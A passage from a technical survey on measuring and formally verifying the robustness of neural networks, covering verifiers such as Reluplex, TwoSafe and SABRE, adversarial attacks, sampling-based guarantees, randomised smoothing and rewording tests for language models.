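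Katz and colleagues took a different approach with their program Reluplex, which first solves only the linear part of the problem, ignoring the ReLU constraints. The bounds it derives while solving often show that a unit must be in one of its two states, and it splits a unit into cases only when necessary. They applied Reluplex to ACAS Xu, a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system of 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each.

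Their test of output-similarity resilience at five inputs of one of these networks shows how unpredictable the computation time is. For four of the inputs, every proof took between 7 and 25 minutes of sequential computation. For the fifth, Reluplex found a counterexample to δ = 0.01 in five seconds, but needed two hours to find one for δ = 0.02. Proving that the input passed at δ = 0.03 took more than ten hours, or two and a half on five machines. Values of δ near the point where the property starts to hold tend to be the hardest to check, because counterexamples there are rare and the property, where it holds, does so only by a small margin.

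Many newer verifiers use branch and bound, which combines fast approximate bounds with splitting. The verifier replaces each undecided ReLU unit with a region between straight lines that contains all its possible values. If the resulting output bounds are tight enough, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier picks a unit, treats its two states as separate problems and computes new bounds for each. In the two-unit network, interval arithmetic over the whole unit square puts z between 0 and 3. After splitting the second unit, z is 2·x1 in one case and x1 + x2 in the other, and both give the true range of 0 to 2.

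Approximate bounds can suggest a counterexample that does not exist, so a verifier should run the network on each suspected counterexample. If the verifier is implemented correctly, such bounds cannot produce a false proof, because the true values always lie inside them. An annual competition, held for the sixth time in 2025, compares verifiers on shared benchmarks, including the ACAS Xu networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* states that local verifiers can handle networks with thousands of neurons.

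Researchers often summarise local proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves label resilience at the chosen ε. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. An exact method could raise the certified accuracies of Leino and colleagues' networks but not lower them, because it would also decide the images on which their Lipschitz certificates were inconclusive.

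Training also affects verification. Adversarial training lowers the loss on perturbations that an attack finds, while certified training, such as Leino and colleagues' method, lowers an upper bound on the loss over all permitted perturbations. Lowering that bound favours weights for which the verifier's bounds are tight.

### The maximum resilience of a whole network

Cheng and colleagues also asked for the largest perturbation that a network tolerates at all sufficiently confident inputs. Write p_i(x) for the probability that the softmax function assigns to class i. For a class m, a confidence parameter α ≥ 1 and a whole number k, their maximum perturbation bound Φ_m is the largest number with the following property:

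for every input x with p_m(x) ≥ α·p_j(x) for all other classes j, and every perturbation r with ℓ1 size below Φ_m, at most k − 1 other classes have a probability of p_m(x + r) or more at x + r.

The bound for the network is the smallest Φ_m over all classes. With k = 1, the bound measures label resilience for confident inputs. In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues used k = 2, which only requires class m to stay among the two most probable, so their figures are not resilience radii in the label form. For example, a braking network with a third class, such as "unknown", could switch from "obstacle" to "clear" and still meet this requirement.

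A solver for linear constraints cannot handle the exponentials in softmax, but the condition p_m ≥ α·p_j is linear in the raw scores, since it holds exactly when the score of m exceeds that of j by at least ln α. This minimum lead is 0.095 for α = 1.1 and 0.53 for α = 1.7. With n classes, meeting the condition for every other class j guarantees m a probability of at least α/(α + n − 1). Cheng and colleagues equate α = 25 with a probability above 0.95, which is right for two classes, but with ten digits the guarantee is only 25/34, or about 74%.

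The solver then looks for the smallest perturbation that breaks the property, with the original input free to lie anywhere in the input space. The smallest network in the study has 27 inputs and 15 hidden units and steers a simulated agent towards apples and away from poison. For one of its outputs the results were as follows, each computed in less than half a second:

| α | Minimum lead, ln α | Φ (in ℓ1) |
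|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.154 |
| 1.2 | 0.182 | 0.301 |
| 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.767 |
| 1.7 | 0.531 | 1.273 |

The network is the same in every row, so the eightfold rise does not come from better training. A higher α excludes the inputs closest to a border, and the remaining inputs need a larger perturbation to cross it. The bound stays between 1.6 and 2.4 times the minimum lead, so most of the increase comes from the larger lead. A supplier who reported only the last row would make the network look much more resilient than one who reported only the first.

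Larger networks limited the choice of α. For networks with 70 hidden units that choose manoeuvres in a highway simulation, Cheng and colleagues ran 360 computations in parallel and still needed up to 37 minutes. They used values of α between 2.3 and 78, and say that the method sometimes relies on high values to handle larger networks. Above a certain α, no input qualifies and the guarantee is empty. A separate, simpler optimisation finds this maximum, so an assessor can check how close a reported α is to it.

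### Tracking the difference between two runs

When both inputs can vary, the constraints must include two copies of the network, one for each input, and a condition that keeps the inputs within ε of each other. Katz and colleagues explain that this is much slower than verifying local resilience because the number of units doubles and the wide range of inputs leaves more of them undecided than a small neighbourhood would. In 2017, Reluplex could verify local resilience for networks with several hundred units, but global resilience only for networks with a few dozen.

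Newer tools use the fact that the two runs are nearly the same. Suppose both inputs of the two-unit network lie in the unit square and ε is 0.1. Bounding each run separately puts z between 0 and 3 in both, which shows only that the two outputs differ by at most 3. Tracking the difference between the runs gives a much tighter bound. Let d1 and d2 be the differences between the two inputs in each coordinate, both between −0.1 and 0.1.

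1. The first unit is always active, so its output differs by exactly d1 + d2.
2. The weighted sum entering the second unit differs by d1 − d2. A ReLU unit never enlarges or reverses a difference, so the unit's output differs by something between 0 and d1 − d2.
3. Enclosing these possibilities between two straight lines gives ½·(d1 − d2) ± 0.1. Adding the first unit's difference shows that z differs by at most 0.3.
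4. Treating positive and negative values of d1 − d2 as separate cases removes the slack. In both, the difference in z lies between d1 + d2 and 2·d1, so it is at most 0.2.

The last figure is exact because the network has output-similarity resilience with δ = 2ε. RaVeN, an earlier verifier, stops after computing bounds like those in step 3. SABRE, which Fukuda and colleagues published in August 2026, adds step 4. It splits on the sign of a difference between the two runs, whereas earlier branch-and-bound methods split on the state of a unit in one run. It chooses the next split by estimating how much each candidate would tighten the final bound.

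TwoSafe, the verifier that *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* introduced in June 2026, also follows the difference through the layers. It describes sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre and several directions, with a separate multiplier between −1 and 1 for each direction. For one coordinate that runs from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.1, the two inputs are

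x = 0.5 + 0.45·e1 + 0.05·e2 and x' = 0.5 + 0.45·e1 + 0.05·e3,

where e1, e2 and e3 are the multipliers. The shared e1 moves both inputs together, and e2 and e3 move them apart by at most 0.1. This covers every pair of inputs in the range that are at most 0.1 apart, and no others.

TwoSafe splits the range of a multiplier rather than the input range, which makes the two parts overlap. A verifier that cut the input range at 0.5 and checked the halves independently would miss pairs such as 0.48 and 0.53, which are on opposite sides of the cut but close enough that they must be checked. The developers checked the proofs of both the encoding and the splitting with Isabelle, a proof-checking program.

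### TwoSafe on four networks

TwoSafe checks both confidence-based forms of global resilience: the symmetric form, which concerns only pairs of predictions with a confidence above κ, and the stricter asymmetric form. The tests covered four networks, with distances in ℓ∞ and a limit of two hours per check. One network predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam, one classifies particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, one belongs to ACAS Xu, and one recognises human activities from sensor values. The table gives the range of tested κ values for which TwoSafe found a proof.

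| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | ε | Symmetric form | Asymmetric form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 4 | 7 | 0.001 and 0.1 | κ = 0.6 (2 s) | κ = 0.6 (1 s) |
| Particles | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | κ ≥ 0.8 (5–58 s) | κ ≥ 0.9 (1–2 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | κ ≥ 0.6 (2 min–1.9 h) | κ ≥ 0.7 (3 min–1.9 h) |
| Activities | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | κ ≥ 0.6 (6–12 s) | κ ≥ 0.6 (1–2 s) |
| Activities | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | κ ≥ 0.9 (7–11 s) | κ = 0.99 (3 s) |

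Below these thresholds, most checks ended without an answer. On the particle network and ACAS Xu, they ran out of time. On the activity network at ε = 0.01, some asymmetric checks also ran out of memory. The only definite failure was a counterexample to the symmetric form on the activity network at ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.6. Two confident predictions with different labels violate both forms, so the counterexample also refutes the asymmetric form, even though TwoSafe ran out of memory when checking that form directly.

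The previous verifier for these properties had handled at most 15 ReLU units. On the particle network, it reported counterexamples in several cases where TwoSafe proved that none exist, and manual inspection showed that these counterexamples were false. The previous verifier approximates the confidence, with an error that grows with the number of classes and can reach 0.40 for five classes.

The result for the activity network is the strongest because the proof covers the full range from −1 to 1 for all 561 inputs. At ε = 0.01, each input may change by up to 1/200 of its range. None of the successful proofs for this network required splitting, possibly because its training included a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which earlier work had found to make verification easier. Proofs may therefore be slower for a network of similar size trained in the usual way.

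The proofs for the bar-exam and particle networks also cover the whole normalised input range, −1 to 1 and −0.5 to 0.5 respectively. The ACAS Xu proof covers a much smaller region. Two of the network's five inputs range from −0.5 to 0.5, but the others are confined to 0.6 to 0.6799, 0.45 to 0.5 and −0.5 to −0.45. If each input can run from −1 to 1, this region is about six millionths of the input space. The guarantee may even apply to no inputs at all. When TwoSafe tested a few points for each network, ACAS Xu was the only one for which it found no prediction above the confidence threshold.

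### SABRE on 817 problems

Fukuda and colleagues tested output-similarity resilience on larger networks, for all pairs of nearby inputs within a given box. SABRE runs RaVeN first and splits only if RaVeN fails. Time limits ranged from seven minutes for ACAS Xu to two hours for the hardest image problems.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Solved after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
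| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 |

RaVeN solved 115 of the 817 problems, and splitting with the newer strategy solved another 204, leaving about 61% undecided. The older strategy, which splits on single units, added at most 98. On CIFAR-10, the newer strategy added more solutions than the older one at ε = 3/256 (8 compared with 4) but fewer at ε = 1/256 (5 compared with 16). Fukuda and colleagues attribute this to the many undecided units in the CIFAR-10 network, because of which each split has only a small effect when the differences between the runs are small.

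The networks are much larger than those TwoSafe handled, but each problem covers a much smaller set of inputs. For the MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, the box contains only images in which every pixel is close in brightness to the same pixel of one particular image. The allowed difference is between 2 and 12 levels out of 256, depending on the problem, and ε is 1 to 3 levels. Even the widest box takes up less than one part in 10^800 of the space of 784-pixel images. A proof covers every pair of similar images in the box, which is more than a local check at the central image, but the assessment still depends on which images the engineer chose.

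### What a confidence threshold leaves out

A high confidence threshold makes a global proof easier by excluding inputs, so the proof's value depends on which inputs remain. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) provide the best evidence on this in *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness*. They fix the perturbation and compute how confident a network must be before no such perturbation can change its label. They measure confidence by how far the highest score exceeds the second highest.

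The program VHAGaR searches for the largest lead at which a permitted perturbation can still change an input's class. It encodes two copies of the network with binary variables and adds relations between the copies. For example, if the perturbation blackens a pixel, the value of a first-layer unit that weights this pixel positively cannot increase. An attack on 10,000 inputs at once supplies a good first answer. The solver then narrows the gap between the largest lead at which it has found a failure and the smallest lead above which it has ruled failures out. It can stop at any time and return both values.

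The table shows results for MNIST classifiers, with the solver running for at most three hours per pair of classes. Each lead is a percentage of the highest lead any input can produce, averaged over classes or pairs of classes. Where the solver did not finish, the table gives a range.

| Network | Perturbation | Lead required | Highest lead of a dataset image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units, adversarially trained | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% |
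| 100 units, adversarially trained | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% |
| 550 units | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% |
| 550 units | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 49–59% | 30% |
| 2,077 units | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 25% | 42% |
| 2,077 units | brightness, up to 0.1 | 9–13% | 42% |
| 2,077 units | rotation by 10° | 79% | 42% |

In the second, fourth and last rows, the required lead exceeds the highest lead that dataset images reach. For a typical class, the guarantee therefore covers no digit in the dataset, although it holds over the whole input space. In the rows for 2,077 units at ε = 0.05 and for brightness, the most confident digits qualify, but the highest lead is not enough to determine how many others do. The required leads are also averages over pairs of classes. Protection against every rival class at once would need a lead at least as high as the largest one required for any single rival.

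The solver searches every possible arrangement of grey pixels, so the inputs that set the required lead may be meaningless noise, and this result does not show that the digits are fragile. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen would prefer to search only meaningful images, but nobody has a formal description of them. Checking only real images, however, misses many failures. For the 100-unit network at ε = 0.1, a search starting from 70,000 dataset images found label changes only up to a lead of 42%, roughly half the true value.

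It is also still unknown whether TwoSafe's guarantee applies to many realistic inputs. On three of its networks, TwoSafe found at least one input above the threshold, so the guarantee is not empty for those networks. An engineer could easily check how often it applies by running the network on recorded data and counting the predictions with a confidence above κ.

### What a proof covers

A proof holds for the network as the constraints describe it. The encodings above use exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after nearly every operation, and rounding alone can change a result close to a class border. This matters in practice for the particle network, whose designers meant it for special-purpose chips with tight limits on time and resources, where networks often use numbers with few digits. An engineer may therefore need two proofs, one for the network and one for the effect of rounding.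 *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* mentions QEBVerif, a separate verifier that bounds the difference between a network and its rounded version. Further training changes the weights, so the network then needs a new proof.

The verifier can also contain errors. Running the network exposes a false counterexample, but there is no comparable check for a false proof. Tobler and colleagues' formally verified certifier addresses this problem for Lipschitz bounds. The Isabelle proofs for TwoSafe cover its central mathematical steps, but the search still relies on a commercial solver.

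Finally, a proof applies only to the chosen perturbations, so a proof for a small ℓ∞ bound does not cover a slight rotation of the camera. VHAGaR can verify rotations directly, but each proof covers only one fixed angle. The required leads are also high. For the 2,077-unit network, proving resilience to shifts of a digit by one to three pixels in each direction requires 99% of the highest possible lead, so the proof covers only inputs that the network assigns to the class with nearly its maximum confidence.

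## Estimating resilience by attacks and sampling

Many networks in use have millions or billions of weights, far more than verifiers can handle over a whole input space. For these networks, most of the evidence about resilience comes from attacks and random samples. An attack can disprove a network's resilience at an input but cannot prove it. Sampling can support positive guarantees, though these allow for some exceptions or hold only with high probability.

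### What an attack can prove

If an attack finds an input x' at a distance less than ε from x that gets a different label, the network is not locally ε-resilient at x. The pair x and x' also refutes global label resilience for that ε. If the attack finds no such input, a different search might still find one.

The two-unit network from the worked example shows how a search can miss a failure. For ε = 0.35 around (0.8, 0.8), reaching the counterexample at (0.45, 0.45) requires lowering both coordinates. An attack that changes only one coordinate at a time misses it. Lowering x2 to 0.45 leaves z at 1.6, and lowering x1 to 0.45 gives z = 1.25, so the output stays "obstacle" both times.

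Real attacks differ just as much. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) ran three searches on one MNIST network with 99.08% accuracy, using ε = 20/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Search | Share of test images for which it found an adversarial example |
|---|---|
| Single gradient step (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 0.01% |
| Step-by-step optimisation (Szegedy and colleagues) | 1.32% |
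| Linear program (Bastani and colleagues) | 7.15% |

A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as no unit switches between its two pieces, so the linear program can find the nearest point within that region at which the second most probable class becomes as probable as the first. It misses adversarial examples outside the region and those assigned to other classes, so even 7.15% is only a lower bound.

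Testing a network with the same attack used to train it can also mislead an engineer. Bastani and colleagues trained the network further on adversarial examples from the step-by-step optimisation. Failures fell by a quarter, from 1.32% to 0.99%, when measured with that optimisation, but only from 7.15% to 6.97% when measured with the linear program, because the network had overfitted to one attack. Training on examples from the linear program instead lowered both figures, to 1.12% and 5.03%.

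### The one-pixel attack

Rueß and Burton support their remark about small perturbations with the one-pixel attack. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) measures a perturbation by the number of pixels it changes and allows only one pixel to change, to any colour. The search needs only the network's class probabilities. It starts from many random one-pixel changes, repeatedly combines them and keeps those that bring the network closer to a wrong answer.

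The attack succeeded on 22.6%, 35.2% or 31.4% of the CIFAR-10 images that the networks had classified correctly, depending on the network. It succeeded on 64% to 73% of images in a version of CIFAR-10 with added noise and other alterations, but that test included images that the networks had already misclassified. An older ImageNet network failed on 16% of images.

A 32 × 32 image with 256 levels for each of three colours has about 17 billion one-pixel variants. One search on the altered images tried at most about 40,000 variants of each, so its failures are weak evidence about the rest. The choice of search again mattered: for one network, changing pixels at random succeeded on 16% of the altered images, while the guided search succeeded on 64%.

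The successful perturbations changed each colour value of the pixel by an average of 123 to 145 levels out of 255, at least 15 times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. According to *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), networks vulnerable to the usual attacks may withstand one-pixel changes, and vice versa.

Su and colleagues suggest that their results weaken Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that many tiny changes add up. But a change of half the brightness range is not tiny, so each explanation can be right about different perturbations.

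### Accuracy under standard attacks

Because results depend so much on the attack, researchers often report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. According to *RobustBench*, the paper behind the main public leaderboard, a large study found that AutoAttack improved on almost all of the evaluations in the original publications. This usually means that it found failures the original attacks had missed. *RobustBench* describes adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular network, as a complement to AutoAttack, since a new defence could be tuned to resist a fixed set.

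Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the leaderboard's networks with ordinary ones in July 2026. The table gives the most resilient network in each category.

| Images | Metric and ε | Correct without attack | Correct under AutoAttack | Best ordinary network, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
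| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

In 2020, Rice and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 result at ε = 8/255 corresponded to an accuracy of 59.8% under a weaker attack, so there has been progress. But under attack, the leading network still misclassifies about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images that it otherwise classifies correctly. These failures prove that it isn't resilient on those images, but its resilience on the others is unknown, so 75.3% is an upper bound on the share of images that it classifies correctly and resiliently.

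The leaderboard may also lag behind current research, because its newest network dates from 2024. Its order is not entirely clear either, since *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different network first on CIFAR-10, one with the same basic design as Bunzel's top-ranked network.

The accuracy gap between resilient networks and the best ordinary network reflects differences in design as well as the accuracy lost to resilience. Bunzel compared networks of the same or a closely related design and found a smaller average loss, ranging from 3.5 percentage points for CIFAR-10 in ℓ2 to 17.5 for CIFAR-100.

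### Combining local results

Accuracy at a single ε leaves out how small the harmful perturbations are. Bastani and colleagues propose two statistics. Write r(x) for the resilience radius at x. Then

frequency(ε) = the probability that r(x) ≤ ε for a randomly drawn input x,

severity(ε) = the average of r(x) over the inputs with r(x) ≤ ε.

A lower value of "severity" is worse, because it means that smaller perturbations are enough to change the label. Here are made-up radii for two networks on ten images, all of which both networks classify correctly:

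| Network | Resilience radii in ℓ∞ | Accuracy at ε = 0.01 | At ε = 0.03 | At ε = 0.045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.015, 0.018, 0.022, 0.024, 0.026, 0.033, 0.034, 0.036, 0.038, 0.040 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| B | 0.002, 0.004, 0.006, 0.013, 0.025, 0.050, 0.060, 0.070, 0.080, 0.090 | 70% | 50% | 50% |

At ε = 0.03 the two networks have the same accuracy and the same frequency of failures, but the severity is 0.021 for A and 0.010 for B. Network A is the better choice if the perturbations are sensor noise of up to 0.01, and B is better if they can reach 0.045.

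Severity can be misleading on its own because it is the average radius of the failures, and removing mild failures lowers that average even if no remaining failure gets worse. When Bastani and colleagues trained their network on examples from the linear program, the frequency of failures fell from 7.15% to 5.03%, but severity worsened, with the average radius dropping from 12.4 to 11.7 grey levels.

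The whole distribution of radii avoids this problem. Bosman, Berger and colleagues estimated this distribution for 12 MNIST networks in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. For up to 100 training and 100 test images per network, they ran a verifier at different values of ε to find the radius to within 0.002. This took almost two hours per image on average. Two of the networks swapped rank as ε increased, as A and B did. At ε = 0.012, one was resilient on 100% of the training images that it classified correctly and the other on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the figures were 49% and 66%.

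Bosman and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between the radii for training and test images. If these networks were sensitive because they had fitted peculiarities of individual training images, one might expect the two distributions to differ. The result is therefore some evidence against the overfitting claim, but it is weak because a comparison of 100 images can detect only large differences and this one leaves out misclassified images.

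For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Fitting such a distribution could make it possible to estimate how often very small radii occur without searching for them. However, a sample of 100 images contains almost no information about failures that affect one image in a thousand, which safety engineers most need to predict. For most of the adversarially trained networks, the radii did not follow a log-normal distribution.

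In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues summarise the distribution by a low quantile, such as the perturbation size that 95% of correctly classified inputs tolerate. An engineer then chooses an acceptable failure rate instead of an ε. The simplest way they estimate the quantile is to sort the measured radii. With 200 radii, about ten should lie below the true 5% quantile, and the quantile lies between the fifth and the seventeenth smallest with about 95% confidence. In tests on three MNIST networks, Kielhöfer and colleagues needed at least 200 images to tell reliably which of two networks was more resilient by this measure, or about 100 if they assumed a log-normal distribution.

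### Guarantees for most inputs

Statistics from a test set describe only the inputs in that set. Extending them to new inputs requires an assumption, usually that the new inputs follow the same probability distribution D as the test set.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, define resilience for random pairs of inputs. With L as in Lipschitz robustness and q for a small failure probability, they require that

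P( ‖f(x') − f(x)‖ ≤ L·‖x' − x‖, given that ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − q,

where x and x' are independent draws from D. This covers the whole distribution, but allows violations for a share q of the close pairs. Mangal and colleagues intend it for systems that nobody is attacking, since an attacker would choose the rare pairs that violate the condition.

Random sampling rarely produces close pairs of inputs. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two random inputs are within 0.01 of each other about 2% of the time. In a ten-dimensional cube with ℓ∞ distances, this happens about once in 10^17 draws. Mangal and colleagues therefore propose running two copies of the network side by side, computing regions that contain every violating pair, and sampling mainly from those regions. They had not yet tested the algorithm when they published it.

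Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, avoid the problem by drawing single inputs and examining the neighbourhood of each. They keep the confidence threshold κ of Athavale and colleagues and proceed as follows:

1. Draw n inputs independently from D.
2. For each input, record the network's confidence and use a verifier or an attack to estimate the resilience radius.
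3. For a chosen ε and κ, look for a counterexample, an input with a confidence of at least κ and a radius below ε.
4. If the sample contains none, conclude that such inputs make up less than a share q of D.

If at least a share p of all inputs reaches the confidence κ, then less than q/p of the confident inputs lack resilience. The sample also provides a check on p. Blohm and colleagues used two settings, each of which gives a conclusion that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

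| Source of the radii | q | p | Confident inputs that may lack resilience | Sample size n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 0.0025 | 0.05 | less than 5% | 31,635 |
| Attack | 0.0001 | 0.01 | less than 1% | 989,534 |

A much smaller sample is enough for a single ε and κ fixed in advance. If a share q of all inputs are counterexamples, the probability that n sampled inputs include none is (1 − q)^n. For q = 0.0001, this probability falls below 1% at about 46,000 inputs. The larger sample lets an engineer choose any ε and κ after seeing the results. Its size does not depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network, because each input contributes only two numbers, a confidence and a radius.

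Blohm and colleagues tested the method on 40 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with up to 9.5 million weights. In 211 of 230 runs, the separate test images were consistent with the guarantee. In the worst runs, about 1.7% of the confident test images violated a bound that allowed 1%. Runs in the slowest group took about five hours each.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how the radii were computed. A verifier gives a radius that the network certainly tolerates. An attack may miss the nearest adversarial example and report too large a radius, so radii found this way show only that this attack rarely succeeds. The tests on the largest networks used an attack.

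The other main assumption is that the sample comes from the distribution the network will meet in use. Blohm and colleagues approximated it by adding random noise to validation images, and they suspect that this explains many of the violations. Their theorem also covers a mismatch. If no set of inputs differs in probability by more than Λ between the two distributions, the bound q/p becomes

(q + Λ) / (p − Λ).

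With q = 0.0001 and p = 0.01, a mismatch of Λ = 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to 12%, and a mismatch of 0.005 raises it above 100%, where it guarantees nothing. For a road camera, an unusually foggy month could easily cause a larger mismatch. An engineer who relies on such a strict guarantee needs strong evidence that the sample is representative.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter studied in 2019, builds a more resilient classifier around a network instead of measuring the network's resilience. The classifier makes many copies of an input and adds independent Gaussian noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to every coordinate of each copy. It then runs the network on all the copies and returns the class with the most votes.

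Let p_A be the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy of x to the winning class, and p_B the highest such probability for any other class. The smoothed classifier then keeps its label for every perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard bell curve has a share p of its area. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.64.

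The formula comes from a worst case. Moving x by a distance t moves the cloud of noisy copies by t. Among all regions that contain a share p_A of the cloud, the region on one side of a flat border can lose the most, which happens when the cloud moves straight towards the other side. Its share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/σ), where Φ(a) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a. With two classes, the winning class keeps its majority as long as this share exceeds one half, which means t < σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

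The same calculation applies at every input, so it also gives a form of global resilience. For each class, the transformed vote share Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most ε/σ between any two inputs that are at most ε apart. On this scale, the smoothed classifier has global output-similarity resilience with δ = ε/σ, whatever the weights of the underlying network. Its label can still change at a border between classes, as the label of any non-constant classifier must.

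In practice, a program has to estimate p_A from the votes. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which for σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.23. Even 100,000 unanimous votes raise the radius only to about 1.9. Every certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong. It also takes many runs of the network, which is a problem for a braking system that must react within a fraction of a second.

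The guarantee is also much weaker in ℓ∞. A change of t in every one of d coordinates has an ℓ2 size of t·√d, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.64/√d. This is about 3/255 for a CIFAR-10 image and about a sixth of one grey level for an image with a million grey pixels. More noise can increase the radius, but only if the network still classifies the noisy images correctly. The certificate applies only to the vote, not to a single run of the original network.

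### Language models

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and predicts how it continues. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so it cannot change by a small numerical amount such as 0.01. The definition of ε-resilience still applies given a metric for texts, but each of the usual metrics has its own difficulty.

Edit distance counts the characters or words that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. It is easy to compute but a poor measure of difference in meaning. "The road is now clear" and "The road is not clear" differ by one character, yet a model that judges whether to brake should treat them differently. As with digital images, global label resilience holds trivially for small ε, here up to 1. For any larger ε, it requires the same label for all texts, because a chain of single edits connects any two of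 them.

Another option is to measure distance between internal representations, the lists of numbers that the model converts its tokens into. These lists vary continuously, so gradient attacks and verifiers can work with them. However, most points near a sentence's representation correspond to no text, so an adversarial point there may be impossible to type. Distances also differ between models, so a radius of 0.1 in one model is not comparable to a radius of 0.1 in another.

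Requiring equivalent answers to texts with the same meaning comes closest to what users want. A person or another model must then judge whether the prompts mean the same thing and whether the answers are equivalent. Small differences in meaning can also accumulate over a chain of rewordings until the last text means something else, so requiring equivalent answers to texts with "nearly the same" meaning brings back the constant-classifier problem.

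Attacks on prompts have the same asymmetry as attacks on images. One faithful rewording that changes the answer proves a failure, provided that the change was not due to chance. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a tester has to switch this off or compare many answers to each version. A search that finds no such rewording proves little, because a prompt can have too many versions to check. If each of 20 words has two suitable synonyms, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, versions. Sampling can still put an upper bound on the failure rate. If 100 randomly chosen versions all get the same answer, then with 95% confidence fewer than 3% of the versions would change it. This bound applies only to this prompt and these synonyms, and an attacker could still search for one of the exceptions.

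## How resilience reduces uncertainty about outputs

Rueß and Burton claim that strong resilience properties considerably reduce uncertainty about a network's input-output behaviour. The claim holds for inputs close to tested ones and for sensor noise with a known limit, but it is much weaker for inputs far from any tested input. Resilience also does not establish whether a stable output is correct.

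### Uncertainty about a deterministic function

A trained network is deterministic, so running it once on an image shows exactly what it outputs for that image. But there are far too many possible images to test them all, and sensor noise makes it impossible to predict exactly which image the network will receive from a given scene.

Rueß and Burton distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more information, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from random effects. Uncertainty about the output on an untested image is epistemic, while uncertainty about which label the next noisy image of a scene will get is aleatoric. But the probability that noise changes the label is fixed, so uncertainty about that probability is epistemic.

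They suggest entropy as a measure of uncertainty. If a label takes its possible values with probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p_i · log2(p_i).

The entropy is 0 if the label is certain and 1 if two labels are equally likely.

### Untested inputs

A test determines the output at one input, and a proof of label resilience extends the result to the whole ball around it. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a classifier that takes a single number as input. Its training examples are 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class and 0.7 and 1 in the other, and it classifies all five correctly. These five results do not determine the labels between the examples. The learned border is at about 0.695, so the resilience radius is 0.295 at the input 0.4 and 0.305 at the input 1. These two radii determine the label everywhere from 0.11 to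 1.30, except at the border.

Verifiers usually check a fixed ε instead. With ε = 0.01 in ℓ∞, each proof covers an interval of length 0.02, so proofs at 50 inputs (0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99) cover the unit interval except for its endpoints and the points where two of the smaller intervals meet. The strict inequality excludes these points, but a slightly larger ε would include them. By the constant-classifier argument, a classifier that outputs two classes can't pass all 50 checks with the larger ε. But if there is only one border between the classes and it lies well inside one of the smaller intervals, the other 49 proofs determine the label on 98% of the unit interval.

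The number of inputs needed is 50^d in d dimensions:

| Dimensions | Inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 312.5 million |
| 784 (an MNIST image) | about 10^1332 |

The ACAS Xu networks for collision avoidance have five inputs. Dividing the range of each input into 50 intervals gives 312.5 million cells, and at one second per proof, one proof for each cell would take about ten years. Even a flat border between two outputs, perpendicular to one axis, would pass through 6.25 million of the cells and leave them undecided.

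A global proof greatly reduces the time this takes. If a network has global output-similarity resilience, one run at the centre of each cell limits the output throughout the cell, and a run of a small network takes far less time than a proof. The engineer still needs 50^d runs, because global resilience guarantees only that nearby inputs have similar outputs, not what those outputs are. That is too many runs for images, so neither local nor global resilience can make testing exhaustive for them.

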